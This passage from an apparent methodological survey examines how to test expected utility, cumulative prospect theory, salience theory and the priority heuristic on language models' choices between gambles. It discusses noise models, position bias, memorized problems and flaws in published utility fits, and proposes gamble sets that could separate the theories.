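
This matters for salience theory, an older theory that also claims context changes a choice by changing the weights. Sun and colleagues show that a language model's choices can shift in the human direction while the weights behind those choices do not follow the human pattern. An Allais paradox or a preference reversal in a language model would therefore be weak evidence for salience theory until someone had checked how the model's choices respond to the payoffs in each state.

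The study by Sun and colleagues does not test salience theory on gambles, and they leave choices under risk to future work. The products have prices and qualities but no probabilities or states. The cues are remarks about the shopping trip, whereas in the 2012 theory the payoffs themselves direct attention. A language model could fail to reweight price and quality after a remark about a treat and yet give too much weight to a state where one gamble pays 0 and the other pays 3,500.

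### What a direct test would need

The best gambles for testing salience theory change the states but keep each option's payoffs and probabilities the same. For example, suppose one ticket out of a hundred decides both options in the pair with 7 and 4. Tickets 1 to 10 pay 7 under the first option, and tickets 1 to 20 pay 4 under the second. The state with 7 against 0 no longer exists, so the most salient state is 0 against 4. Salience theory with linear value now predicts choosing the 4 at any discount, whereas with independent draws and a discount of 0.7 it predicted the 7. EV, expected utility, CPT and the priority heuristic each predict the same choice in both versions.

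To test salience theory, the prompt would have to state how the gambles' draws are related. Bordalo and colleagues found that people told nothing about this choose much as they do when told that the draws are independent, but we can't assume the same of a language model. To test the priority heuristic, the researcher would need to specify in advance which gambles it covers, including the limit on the ratio of expected values, to avoid dropping inconvenient gambles later.

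Salience theory produces a value for each option, so noise can be modeled with the same logit as for CPT, with $\delta$ and the sensitivity as free parameters. The logit needs the denominator of the weights, which the short inequality used above to find the threshold leaves out. Omitting it doesn't change which option has the higher value, but it does change the size of the difference, which the logit also uses. In the example at $\delta = 0.7$, the gamble leads by 98 without the denominator and by 184 with it, and the ratio between the two figures varies from gamble to gamble.

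The priority heuristic has no values to put into a logit. Taken literally it gives its chosen option a probability of 1, so a single contrary answer makes the likelihood of the whole data set zero. The simplest remedy is a constant error rate $\varepsilon$: the language model gives the heuristic's answer with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and the other answer with probability $\varepsilon$. If $m$ of $n$ answers agree with the heuristic, the likelihood is

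$$L = (1-\varepsilon)^{m}\, \varepsilon^{\,n-m},$$

which is highest at $\varepsilon = 1 - m/n$. With nine of ten answers in agreement, the best error rate is 0.1 and the log-likelihood is −3.25, against −6.93 for guessing. The error rate has to be the same for every gamble, since a separate one for each would simply copy the observed choice rates. It also has to stay at or below 0.5. Otherwise the heuristic would earn a high score from a language model that reliably did the opposite.

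A constant error rate allows the priority heuristic to be compared with the other theories, but perhaps leaves it at a slight disadvantage. The heuristic then predicts the same choice rate for the 5,000 gamble, where the minimum gains differ by seven times the threshold, as for the pair with 7 and 4, where the difference in probabilities only just reaches its threshold. A logit lets EV and CPT predict more errors when the options are close in value. One could give the heuristic a separate error rate for each step, or let errors become rarer as the difference grows past the threshold. Either change would probably improve its fit, but would add parameters to a rule whose main attraction is that it has none.

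## How the assumed noise affects which theory wins

A comparison that gives the priority heuristic a constant error rate and the other theories a logit tests these noise assumptions along with the theories. Giving every theory a logit doesn't remove the problem, because a logit can compare utilities, sums of money or other quantities, and each version predicts different choice rates. According to *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), researchers cannot use choice rates to test expected utility without some model of the noise.

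Research on people shows that the assumed noise can change which theory fits best. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, combined eight value functions, eight weighting functions and four choice rules into 256 versions of CPT, and fitted each to the choices of 96 people over 90 pairs of gambles. The best function for one part of the theory depended on the functions used for the other parts. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna, in *Models of stochastic choice and decision theories*, combined seven theories with five models of noise and found that the ranking of the theories changed with the noise model.

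### Where a language model's noise comes from

Part of a language model's noise follows a known formula. The model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of A among valid answers is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)/\tau}} ,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two letters and $\tau$ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this sampling rule is exactly the logit of economic choice theory, with scores in the place of utilities. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the sensitivity.

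The proof is about scores, however, and does not show that the gap between two scores is proportional to a gap in expected utility or CPT value, which is a further assumption. Buchanan and Foster tested one version of that assumption with choices between portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. In seven open models, whose scores they could read directly, a simple utility function of return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the score gaps. Reading the scores involves no sampling, so the remaining variation is error in the utility function. A researcher who sees only one sampled letter per pair cannot separate errors in the theory from the randomness of sampling, so the fitted sensitivity reflects both.

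Noise can also differ between models at the same temperature. Buchanan and Foster found that the scale linking utility to scores differed about fortyfold across models. At temperature 1, an advantage of one percentage point in risk-adjusted return raises the choice rate from 0.50 to 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B and to 0.81 in Gemma-4-31B.

Many researchers also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. Suppose the temperature is 0.7, the threshold is 0.9, and the letters A and B share all the probability. Once one letter reaches 0.9, at a score gap of about 1.54, the software discards the other. The same gap would give a choice rate of 0.82 at temperature 1 without the threshold. With the threshold, the model gives that answer every time, so the choice rate jumps from just under 0.9 to 1. A logit choice rule has no such jump, so Buchanan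 and Foster turned the threshold off.

These formulas apply when the model answers immediately. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that with reasoning on, the model samples many tokens before it answers. Two runs can then reach the final letter by different arguments, perhaps with different attitudes to risk. A logit with fixed parameters does not account for this variation between runs.

In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) simulated agents whose parameters varied from choice to choice and who also made logit errors. One agent's utility exponent varied uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4, with a risk-averse average of 0.9. Offered 10 dollars with probability 0.5 or 5 dollars for sure, this agent chose the gamble 53% of the time, as if it were risk-seeking. In other simulations, the weighting parameter varied around 1, so the agents did not distort probabilities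 on average. A fit that allowed for logit errors but not for this variation returned a parameter below 1, which is usually read as overweighting of small probabilities. CPT could therefore spuriously beat expected utility on choices from a reasoning model that treats probabilities correctly on average.

### Four choice rules

The pair with 5,000 and 3,500 shows how much the noise rule matters even under a single theory. An expected-utility agent with exponent 0.5 prefers the sure amount at any stakes. A logit on utility differences compares the gamble's expected utility of 56.6 with the sure amount's 59.2. A logit on certainty equivalents compares the gamble's 3,200 dollars with the sure 3,500. A constant error rate does not depend on the size of the difference. In the table, each rule is set so that the agent chooses the sure amount at a rate of 0.90 at the original stakes, and then the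 stakes are changed.

| Gamble's prize, or sure amount | Logit on utilities | Logit on certainty equivalents | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, or 35 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 500, or 350 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 5,000, or 3,500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50,000, or 35,000 | 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |

If a language model answers consistently at all stakes, a researcher who fits the logit on utilities to its choices may conclude that expected utility is wrong when only the noise rule is. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that expected utility with noise, fitted to small stakes, generally makes counterintuitive predictions about larger ones. One remedy is "contextual utility", which Wilcox proposed in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*. It scales the noise to the range of payoffs in the pair and would predict 0.90 in every row.

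Another weakness of the logit on utilities is that it can predict that more risk-averse agents will choose a gamble more often. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) illustrates this with a choice between 5 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 0.1 and 1 dollar otherwise. It uses CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) utility, a standard family in which a single number measures risk aversion. Agents prefer the gamble only if that number is below 0.19. As the number rises, the predicted rate of choosing the gamble falls at first, but beyond 0.75 it climbs again toward one half. This happens because high risk aversion makes the differences between the payoffs' utilities tiny compared with the noise, so an extremely cautious agent appears to be guessing.

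This limits how high the estimated risk aversion can be. In data from 253 people, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated a risk aversion of 0.66 with the usual logit and 0.75 when they put the noise in the risk-aversion parameter instead. For the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

A logit on certainty equivalents avoids the squeeze, because certainty equivalents stay in dollars however cautious the agent is. It is unsettled which rule describes people best. In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024), contextual utility fitted the most participants when everyone had the same noise level, followed by the logit on certainty equivalents. When each person could have a different noise level, a rule introduced in the paper fitted the most.

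A constant error rate describes people's choices poorly. In the experiments that Stott reviewed, people reversed 10% to 30% of their choices when asked again, and did so more often on some questions than on others. For a language model that answers with one letter, a constant error rate would require the gap between the two letters' scores to be the same size for every pair of gambles, whichever letter scored higher. That seems unlikely, though a constant rate might describe a reasoning model that occasionally misreads the question.

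A language model may also need a term for preferring the first-listed option, a constant $c$ added inside the logit:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\theta\,(V(A) - V(B)) + c\,]}} .$$

Buchanan and Foster measured how strongly models prefer one answer letter by offering the same portfolio under both letters. Six of the seven open models favored the first letter. Llama-3.1-8B chose its less favored letter about 42% of the time, while Qwen3-14B did so about once in 2,000 choices. If Qwen's preference applied in full to every pair, it would outweigh a difference of roughly 12 percentage points in risk-adjusted return. But Buchanan and Foster report that the models follow position only when the options are equal or nearly so, in which case a constant term for position would overcorrect on pairs that differ clearly.

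*GYROval* (2026) summarizes a disagreement among researchers over whether such a lean is toward the first place or toward the letter A. Swapping the gambles while leaving the letters in place cancels either lean, but only if the researcher combines the results from the two orders correctly. Suppose the model prefers a gamble by a score gap of 1, which alone would give a choice rate of 0.73, and the first option gets a bonus of 3. The model then chooses the gamble at a rate of 0.98 when it is listed first and 0.12 when it is listed second. Averaging these rates gives 0.55 instead of 0.73, while averaging the score gaps, 4 and −2, recovers the true gap of 1.

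Averaging the rates from the two orders instead makes a firm preference look like a noisy one. Order can have a large effect. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where language models chose between pairs of texts, the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 0.11 to 0.92 across 27 runs. With only ten answers per order, all ten often agree, which makes the score gap impossible to calculate. Fitting $c$ together with the other parameters is then more practical.

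### Six open models and 10,000 pairs

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted a range of utility functions to six small open models. Two were base models, trained only to continue text, and two were versions of these trained to follow instructions. The others were a mathematics model and a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues generated two datasets of 10,000 pairs of gambles, one with equal expected values within each pair and one with different expected values. Each gamble offered two possible gains, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 for the larger, and had an expected value between 100 and 1,000 dollars.

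They recorded one choice per pair, sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, and discarded a question if five attempts brought no valid answer. For each utility function, they assumed a logit on utility differences, with no term for position. They fitted each function with a Bayesian method, updating a prior (a distribution of plausible values for each parameter) with the observed choices. They then scored each fitted function by its accuracy, the percentage of choices it predicted correctly on pairs held back from fitting.

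The table gives the accuracies of four of the seven reported functions for pairs with different expected values. A dash means the fit did not converge.

| Language model | Power | CRRA | Prospect value function | Epstein-Zin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 50.80 | 52.28 | 50.04 | 69.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.76 | 55.76 | 56.00 | 93.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 70.96 | 74.86 | 71.72 | 69.40 |
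| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.96 | 82.72 | 71.72 | 69.40 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | – | 57.12 | – | 73.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | – | 53.16 | – | 31.20 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that different language models follow different utility functions, and that the instruction-trained ones fit standard functions best. But the four functions in the table are so closely related that the gaps in fit between them cannot support these conclusions.

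### One ranking under four names

CRRA utility with risk aversion $r$ is

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r} - 1}{1 - r} .$$

When $r$ is below 1, CRRA utility is power utility with exponent $1 - r$, shifted by a constant and divided by a positive constant, so both rank gambles by expected utility in the same order. CRRA is more general only because it also allows $r$ to be 1 or more, which power utility with a positive exponent can't represent.

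Every payoff was a gain, so loss aversion and the exponent for losses never enter the calculation, and the prospect value function is also power utility. Wang and colleagues mention priors for probability weighting, but they score only the value function in their table, so the prospect column doesn't test prospect theory. They also list linear utility, which is EV, among their candidates but don't report its accuracy, so we can't tell whether any of the functions beat EV.

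Epstein-Zin utility looks more distinctive. Economists designed it to separate a person's attitude to risk from the willingness to shift consumption over time. A single gamble involves no shift over time, and the formula as Wang and colleagues implemented it reduces to

$$U = \left[(1-b)\,\varepsilon^{\rho} + b\,C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad C = \left(\sum_i p_i\, x_i^{1-r}\right)^{1/(1-r)} .$$

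Here $C$ is the gamble's certainty equivalent under CRRA, $b$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, $\rho$ depends on the attitude to time, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents numerical errors. For any $b$ and $\rho$, $U$ rises when $C$ rises, so this function ranks gambles the same way CRRA does at the same $r$.

The one exception arises because the program replaces the sum inside $C$ with $\varepsilon$ when the sum is smaller than $\varepsilon$. At the risk aversion fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an $\varepsilon$ of one millionth would make all gambles with certainty equivalents above about 234 dollars tie, while an $\varepsilon$ of one hundred-millionth would never apply. Wang and colleagues say only that $\varepsilon$ is small.

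### Why equivalent functions scored differently

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fitted risk aversion in the Epstein-Zin function was 3.53 and the discount factor was 0.999. With these values, $U$ is within 0.3% of the certainty equivalent. In practice, therefore, the 93.88% entry and the 55.76% entry beside it both use CRRA as the theory of value but assume different noise. The first applies a logit to certainty equivalents, and the second applies it to utility differences.

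One of the sample questions shows how much the two rules' predictions can differ. Option A pays 500 dollars with probability 0.6 and 200 otherwise, and option B pays 1,000 with probability 0.3 and 50 otherwise. At a risk aversion of 3.5, the certainty equivalents are about 273 and 58 dollars, a clear preference for A. But the expected utilities differ by only 0.000016, so a logit on that difference needs a sensitivity of about 140,000 to predict A with probability 0.9. The prior of Wang and colleagues puts 95% of its weight on sensitivities below 4, where the predicted probability of A is about 0.5. The fit would then have to use a lower risk aversion, at which utilities differ enough to affect the prediction but the gambles are ranked differently.

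This explanation assumes that they fitted CRRA to payoffs in dollars. They mention rescaling payoffs only for CARA, another utility function, but they may have done so for Epstein-Zin too. Otherwise, its estimated sensitivity of 55.6 would make a difference of ten cents almost always determine the choice, which is hard to reconcile with a function that mispredicts about 6% of choices. If they also rescaled payoffs for CRRA, its utilities would not be so small, and something else would have to explain the gap.

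The noise rule is probably not the only cause. By a rough calculation, EV and the fitted Epstein-Zin function rank about two-thirds of pairs drawn this way in the same order. Power utility includes EV as a special case, so it should have scored above 60% even with a poor estimate of risk aversion. The fit that scored 55.76% seems to have missed better parameter values.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CRRA scored 82.72% and power utility 70.96%. The fitted CRRA function had a risk aversion of 0.564 and a sensitivity of 0.883. Power utility with an exponent of 0.436 and a sensitivity of about 2.0, both well within the priors, gives identical choice probabilities for every pair of gambles. The gap of nearly 12 points must therefore come from the fitting or the reporting, not from noise. When the gambles had equal expected values, power utility scored 42.48% and the prospect value function 62.44% for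 the same model, although the two are the same function.

A reporting error is a likely cause. The two Qwen2.5-7B rows have identical accuracies, to the second decimal, for every one of the seven functions except CRRA. Two models that answered thousands of questions separately would be unlikely to agree so exactly. Their fitted sensitivities also have the same mean, standard deviation and interval, although their risk aversions differ. When the gambles have equal expected values, four of the seven accuracies are the same in both rows, and two of the others differ by exactly 20 points. Someone may have copied figures from one row to the other, and until Wang and colleagues clarify this, the Qwen results can't support a ranking of utility functions.

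Another pair of scores is hard to explain by theory. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gambles with equal expected values, Epstein-Zin scored 82.98% and CARA 20.12%, so predicting the opposite of CARA every time would have scored almost 80%. The priors restrict both functions to risk-averse agents, who all make the same choice when one gamble is a wider spread around the same mean. If the two gambles in each pair were drawn independently, more than half of the pairs are of this kind, and the two functions should have disagreed much less often.

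### Poor fits for base models

No function predicted the base models' choices as well as Epstein-Zin predicted those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best accuracy was 69.60% for base Llama and 74.86% for base Qwen. For the distilled DeepSeek reasoning model it was only 60.12%, from a function not in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models make decisions in a more complicated way.

The fitted parameters for the Llama base model give little support to any particular pattern, because thousands of choices barely moved them from their priors. Risk aversion averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 0.80 and 0.60 under the prior alone, and the other three parameters also stayed close to their priors. The 69.60% is therefore roughly what a generic, mildly cautious agent would have scored. The same is true of the mathematics model.

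Low accuracy can also have simpler causes than a complicated pattern. If a language model chooses one option 70% of the time on every pair, no theory can predict more than 70% of single answers on average, however well it describes the preference. A bias toward the letter A would lower the accuracy of every utility function, because the choice rule had no term for it. Wang and colleagues asked each question only once, so these possibilities can't be separated using their data. Asking each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, would show how much of the shortfall comes from sampling and how much from position.

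## Which gambles can tell the theories apart

A comparison can rank the theories only if they predict different choices for some of its pairs of gambles. Asking each question many times, in both orders, gives accurate choice rates but doesn't remove this requirement.

### What some sets cannot show

A set with only gains, like the 20,000 pairs that Wang and colleagues generated, carries no information about loss aversion.

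Adding coin-flip gambles, with a 50% chance of winning $G$ and a 50% chance of losing $L$, only partly solves the problem. CPT accepts such a gamble if $w^{+}(0.5)\,G^{\alpha} > \lambda\, w^{-}(0.5)\,L^{\alpha}$, where $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$ are the weights for gains and losses. A researcher can therefore estimate the loss aversion λ from these choices only in combination with the ratio of the two weights. With the median human parameters, the weights are 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, so a researcher who assumed undistorted probabilities would estimate λ at about 2.43 instead of 2.25.

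A set made up only of 50:50 gambles also can't show the shape of probability weighting, because it tests the curve at only one point. The usual curve with γ = 0.61 gives a probability of 0.5 a weight of 0.42, and so does the curve $w(p) = p^{1.25}$. The two curves therefore predict the same choices throughout the set, even though the usual curve overweights long shots and the other underweights them. A probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.19 under the usual curve and 0.06 under the other.

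A large gap in expected value also makes a pair less useful for telling the theories apart. In a choice between 5,000 with probability 0.8 and a sure 1,000, EV, CPT with the human medians, salience theory at δ = 0.7 and EU with any exponent above 0.14 all predict the gamble. The priority heuristic doesn't cover the pair, because one expected value is four times the other. If 80 of a set's 100 pairs are like this, those four theories can differ by at most 20 percentage points in accuracy, and all of them will score well if the model usually takes the gamble in those 80 pairs.

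Pairs with equal expected values create the opposite problem. EV with a logit predicts a choice rate of 0.5 for each pair at any sensitivity, so even a slight consistent preference counts against it. Such pairs also don't show how strong the preference is. Offered 5,000 with probability 0.8 or a sure 4,000, an EU agent with exponent 0.99 and one with exponent 0.5 both prefer the sure amount. They disagree only when the sure amount is lower, for example 3,900.

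In research on people, the model that predicts best has depended on the choice of gambles. He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 models on 19 datasets, and a version of CPT predicted best. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, repeated the comparison with BEAST included. BEAST adds the difference in expected value to the average of a few imagined outcomes, some of them drawn in a biased way, which may mean that all payoffs are equally likely or that the worst one is always drawn. CPT did very well on gambles researchers had designed by hand. When the gambles were drawn at random and the models had to predict new people's choices, BEAST matched or beat it. One likely reason is that researchers often design gambles to produce the effects CPT was built to explain.

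### A common-ratio pair

One classic design tests expected utility without requiring the researcher to know the utility function. It starts with a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, then divides all the chances of winning by the same number. Dividing by four turns the running example into a second choice:

- 5,000 with probability 0.80, or 3,500 for sure
- 5,000 with probability 0.20, or 3,500 with probability 0.25

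Adding a constant to a utility function changes no choices, so we can set $u(0) = 0$. An EU agent then takes the 5,000 gamble in the original pair if $0.8\,u(5{,}000) > u(3{,}500)$. Dividing both sides by four gives

$$0.20\,u(5{,}000) > 0.25\,u(3{,}500),$$

which is the condition for taking it in the scaled-down pair. The agent must therefore choose the same side both times, whatever its utility function.

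CPT doesn't have this constraint, because its weights do not shrink in proportion to the probabilities. With an exponent of 0.88, the value of 5,000 is 1.37 times the value of 3,500, so CPT predicts a choice of the 5,000 gamble if the weight on 5,000 is more than 0.73 times the weight on 3,500.

| Pair | Weight of 5,000 | Weight of 3,500 | Ratio of weights | Value of 5,000 gamble | Value of other option | CPT's choice |
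|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.607 | 1 | 0.61 | 1,093 | 1,315 | 3,500 |
| Scaled down | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.90 | 469 | 382 | 5,000 |

In the scaled-down pair, the 5,000 gamble is worth about 1.23 times as much as the alternative, so the agent switches. Economists call this switch the common-ratio effect. Kahneman and Tversky found it with prizes of 4,000 and 3,000, where 80% of people chose a sure 3,000 over a chance of 4,000, but 65% chose the chance of 4,000 once both probabilities were a quarter as large.

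A switch counts against EU but does not establish CPT, since the priority heuristic also predicts it. In the scaled-down pair, both minimum gains are zero and the probabilities of those minimums differ by only 0.05, so the heuristic next compares the maximum gains and selects the gamble offering 5,000. Salience theory with linear value predicts the same choice at any δ, so it also predicts a switch if δ is below 0.58.

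An intermediate pair can separate CPT from the heuristic. Multiplying the original probabilities by 0.6 gives 5,000 with probability 0.48 or 3,500 with probability 0.60. The chances of getting nothing differ by 0.12, so the heuristic still predicts a choice of the 3,500. CPT with the human medians predicts the 5,000, because its prediction switches once the probabilities have fallen by about 6%.

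An agent that distorts probabilities can still choose the 5,000 both times, as one with an exponent of 0.88 and a mild distortion (γ = 0.9) would. If 3,900 replaces 3,500 in both pairs, the same agent takes the sure amount in the original pair and the 5,000 in the scaled-down one. The test works only when the two options are close in value to the agent, so a researcher needs to try several sure amounts.

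*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* measured how easy it is to miss the effect. It calculated the choices of a CPT agent, whose exponent and γ were both 0.8, for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 10.5% of the combinations produced the switch, and in all of those the sure amount was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the gamble's expected value. The ratio for 3,500 and 4,000 is 0.875, which is within that range.

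### When the choices are noisy

A difference in choice rates between the two pairs is not enough to reject EU. Suppose an EU agent has exponent 0.5 and a logit on utilities, with the sensitivity set so that it chooses the sure 3,500 at a rate of 0.90. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, so the rate of choosing 3,500 falls to 0.63, closer to 0.5, even though the agent has not distorted any probabilities.

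*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* recommends checking instead which option the agent chooses more than half the time in each pair. Under EU with logit noise, or many other kinds of noise, this majority choice must be the same in both pairs. By this test, 41% of 143 published designs with people show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse.

The stricter test can still detect CPT. In simulations with a noisy CPT agent, it rejected EU in 9,727 of 10,000 runs. A more permissive criterion, which allows EU with almost any pattern of errors, rejected EU in only 3 runs.

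Some economists prefer to ask for certainty equivalents, as several studies of language models do. But a noisy, risk-averse EU agent can have average certainty equivalents that differ between the original and scaled-down gambles, so such a difference is also weak evidence against EU.

When a language model chooses each gamble about half the time, the majority test needs more than ten answers. A model that is indifferent between two gambles will still choose a given one at least six times out of ten in 38% of runs.

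### Testing the axioms directly

The common-ratio test checks independence, one of the four axioms behind expected utility. Independence requires that mixing both options with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. In the scaled-down pair, the third gamble is a certainty of getting nothing. The other axioms are completeness, which requires a ranking of any two gambles; transitivity, which rules out cycles of preference; and continuity, which requires some mixture of a better and a worse gamble to be exactly as good as one in between.

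CPT meets all of these conditions except independence, because it gives every gamble a single value that changes smoothly with the probabilities. Therefore, only a test of independence can favor CPT over EU. Tests of transitivity can separate salience theory and the priority heuristic from EV, EU and CPT. The first two compare the options with each other and so permit cyclic preferences, which the other three rule out.

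Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms on several families of language models. To test independence, they checked whether a model's preference between two gambles stayed the same when both were mixed with a third. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that did not.

However, the independence result provides little evidence for choosing between EU and CPT. Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize monetary gain in that test, and their sample question offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is plainly better, so a CPT agent would pass too. A question can separate the theories only if the preferred option could reasonably change after mixing, as it can in a common-ratio pair.

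Cycles seem to be uncommon in language models. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found that they generally satisfied transitivity. All the violations were in versions trained for chat or to follow instructions.

### Six conditions on portfolio choices

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Buchanan and Foster, tested whether models' choices met six conditions before fitting any utility function. These tests added five proprietary models to the seven open ones. All twelve chose between portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores among the twelve, where 1 is full compliance.

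| Condition | What it required in this test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the answer is one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | two identical portfolios are equally likely to be chosen | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | a portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | choices among three portfolios do not form a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
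| Continuity | preference passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

All twelve models satisfied monotonicity and continuity. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score for transitivity, and the other eleven scored at least 0.957. Most failed reflexivity badly because they preferred one letter or position.

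No model fully met independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gemma-4-31B scored lowest, at 0.122, which corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one of the two original portfolios over the other. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 17%. Usually the preferred portfolio stayed the same and only the strength of the preference changed.

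If adding a third option changes the odds between the other two, that is a problem for any theory that values each option separately and converts the values to choice probabilities using a logit with a fixed sensitivity. Such a theory predicts that the odds stay the same. Salience theory allows them to change, but the change isn't good evidence for it, because language models with a strong position bias also tended to change their odds more, and a longer menu might change the sensitivity without changing the values.

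Buchanan and Foster then fitted a quadratic utility function, in which the value of a portfolio is

$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the aversion to risk. This is expected utility with $u(x) = x - \beta x^2$. Every model had a positive β, and the estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. To see what the range means, compare a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% and a return of 6% with a standard deviation of 15%. The formula favors the riskier portfolio if β is below 0.0054. Qwen3-8B, at 0.0031, would therefore take it, and Ministral-3-8B, at 0.0114, would take the safer one.

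A good fit by this function can't show whether EU predicts better than CPT. The study did not test EU's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of gambles and is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition about a third option on the menu. The portfolios also came without stated probabilities, so a weighting function had none to distort unless the researcher assumed a distribution of returns.

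### Gambles the model may have memorized

Early tests of language models on the Allais paradox, which also concerns the independence axiom, gave conflicting results. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* found that GPT-3.5 violated independence, but in the opposite direction from people. *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* reported that GPT-4 showed neither the Allais pattern nor the common-ratio effect.

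Such results are hard to interpret because a language model was probably trained on text about these problems. Its choices can look like evidence for CPT if it repeats the usual human answer, or for EU if it repeats the textbook correction. *Machine Psychology* (2023) warned that many studies reuse psychology experiments without changing the wording, which lets a model reproduce familiar text. The practice continues to some extent; *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) based several of its questions on problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper.

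Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily a model copies a published bias in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B reports on human loss aversion, including the abstracts of three meta-analyses with average λ estimates of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. They then offered the models coin-flip gambles with a gain of $6 and various losses. The models showed more loss aversion after reading reports of stronger loss aversion, even though the papers described it as a bias.

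That is only indirect evidence about memorized gambles, because the reports were in the prompt. In the test with abstracts, the instructions were also to answer using only the information provided, which encourages copying. Still, the result suggests that a description of human behavior can produce human-like parameters in a model that would otherwise choose differently.

The usual remedy is to change the numbers, but this can also change what the theories predict. Salience theory, for example, makes a different prediction when 5,000 and 3,500 replace 4,000 and 3,000. Multiplying both payoffs by the same unusual factor is safer. With 5,480 and 4,110, the ratio of the payoffs is the same as in Kahneman and Tversky's problem, and each of the five theories predicts the same choice as before (for EU, as long as the exponent stays the same).

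New numbers prevent a model from repeating a memorized answer, but it may still recognize the type of problem. Researchers can make this less likely by using a program to generate many pairs of gambles and asking each question in a separate conversation. They can also include the famous version of a problem. If a model answers it differently from the rescaled versions, memory is a likely explanation.

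### A set that could separate all five theories

Five questions are enough for each theory to predict a different pattern of answers. In the table, CPT uses the median human parameters, and salience theory uses a linear value function and δ = 0.7. The last question uses the numbered tickets described earlier, so a single draw determines the outcome of both options.

| Pair | EV | EU | CPT | Salience theory | Priority heuristic |
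|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at 0.80, or 3,500 for sure | 5,000 | either | 3,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| 5,000 at 0.48, or 3,500 at 0.60 | 5,000 | same as above | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| 5,000 at 0.20, or 3,500 at 0.25 | 5,000 | same as above | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 7 at 0.10, or 4 at 0.20, separate draws | 4 | either | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 at 0.10, or 4 at 0.20, one shared draw | 4 | same as above | 7 | 4 | 4 |

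EU can still match EV here, since any exponent between 0.63 and 1.24 gives the same five answers. Telling them apart requires a series of sure amounts close to the gamble's expected value. For example, replacing the sure 3,500 with 3,900 is enough to separate EV from EU with an exponent of 0.88.

A fuller set would vary these features widely:

- **Probabilities** from about 0.01 to 0.99, with some sure amounts, to trace the whole weighting curve.
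- **Signs**, with pure gains, pure losses and mixed gambles at several probabilities, to separate loss aversion from probability weighting.
- **Expected values**, mostly with ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, plus a few pairs where one option is plainly better, to check that the model understands the task.
- **Stakes**, with the same pair at several scales, to help separate the utility function from the noise rule.
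- **Number of outcomes**, including gambles with three payoffs, to test CPT's rule for weighting by rank.

Ge and colleagues chose their three pairs of gambles to vary the stakes, probabilities and closeness in expected value, but three pairs can cover only a few combinations of these.

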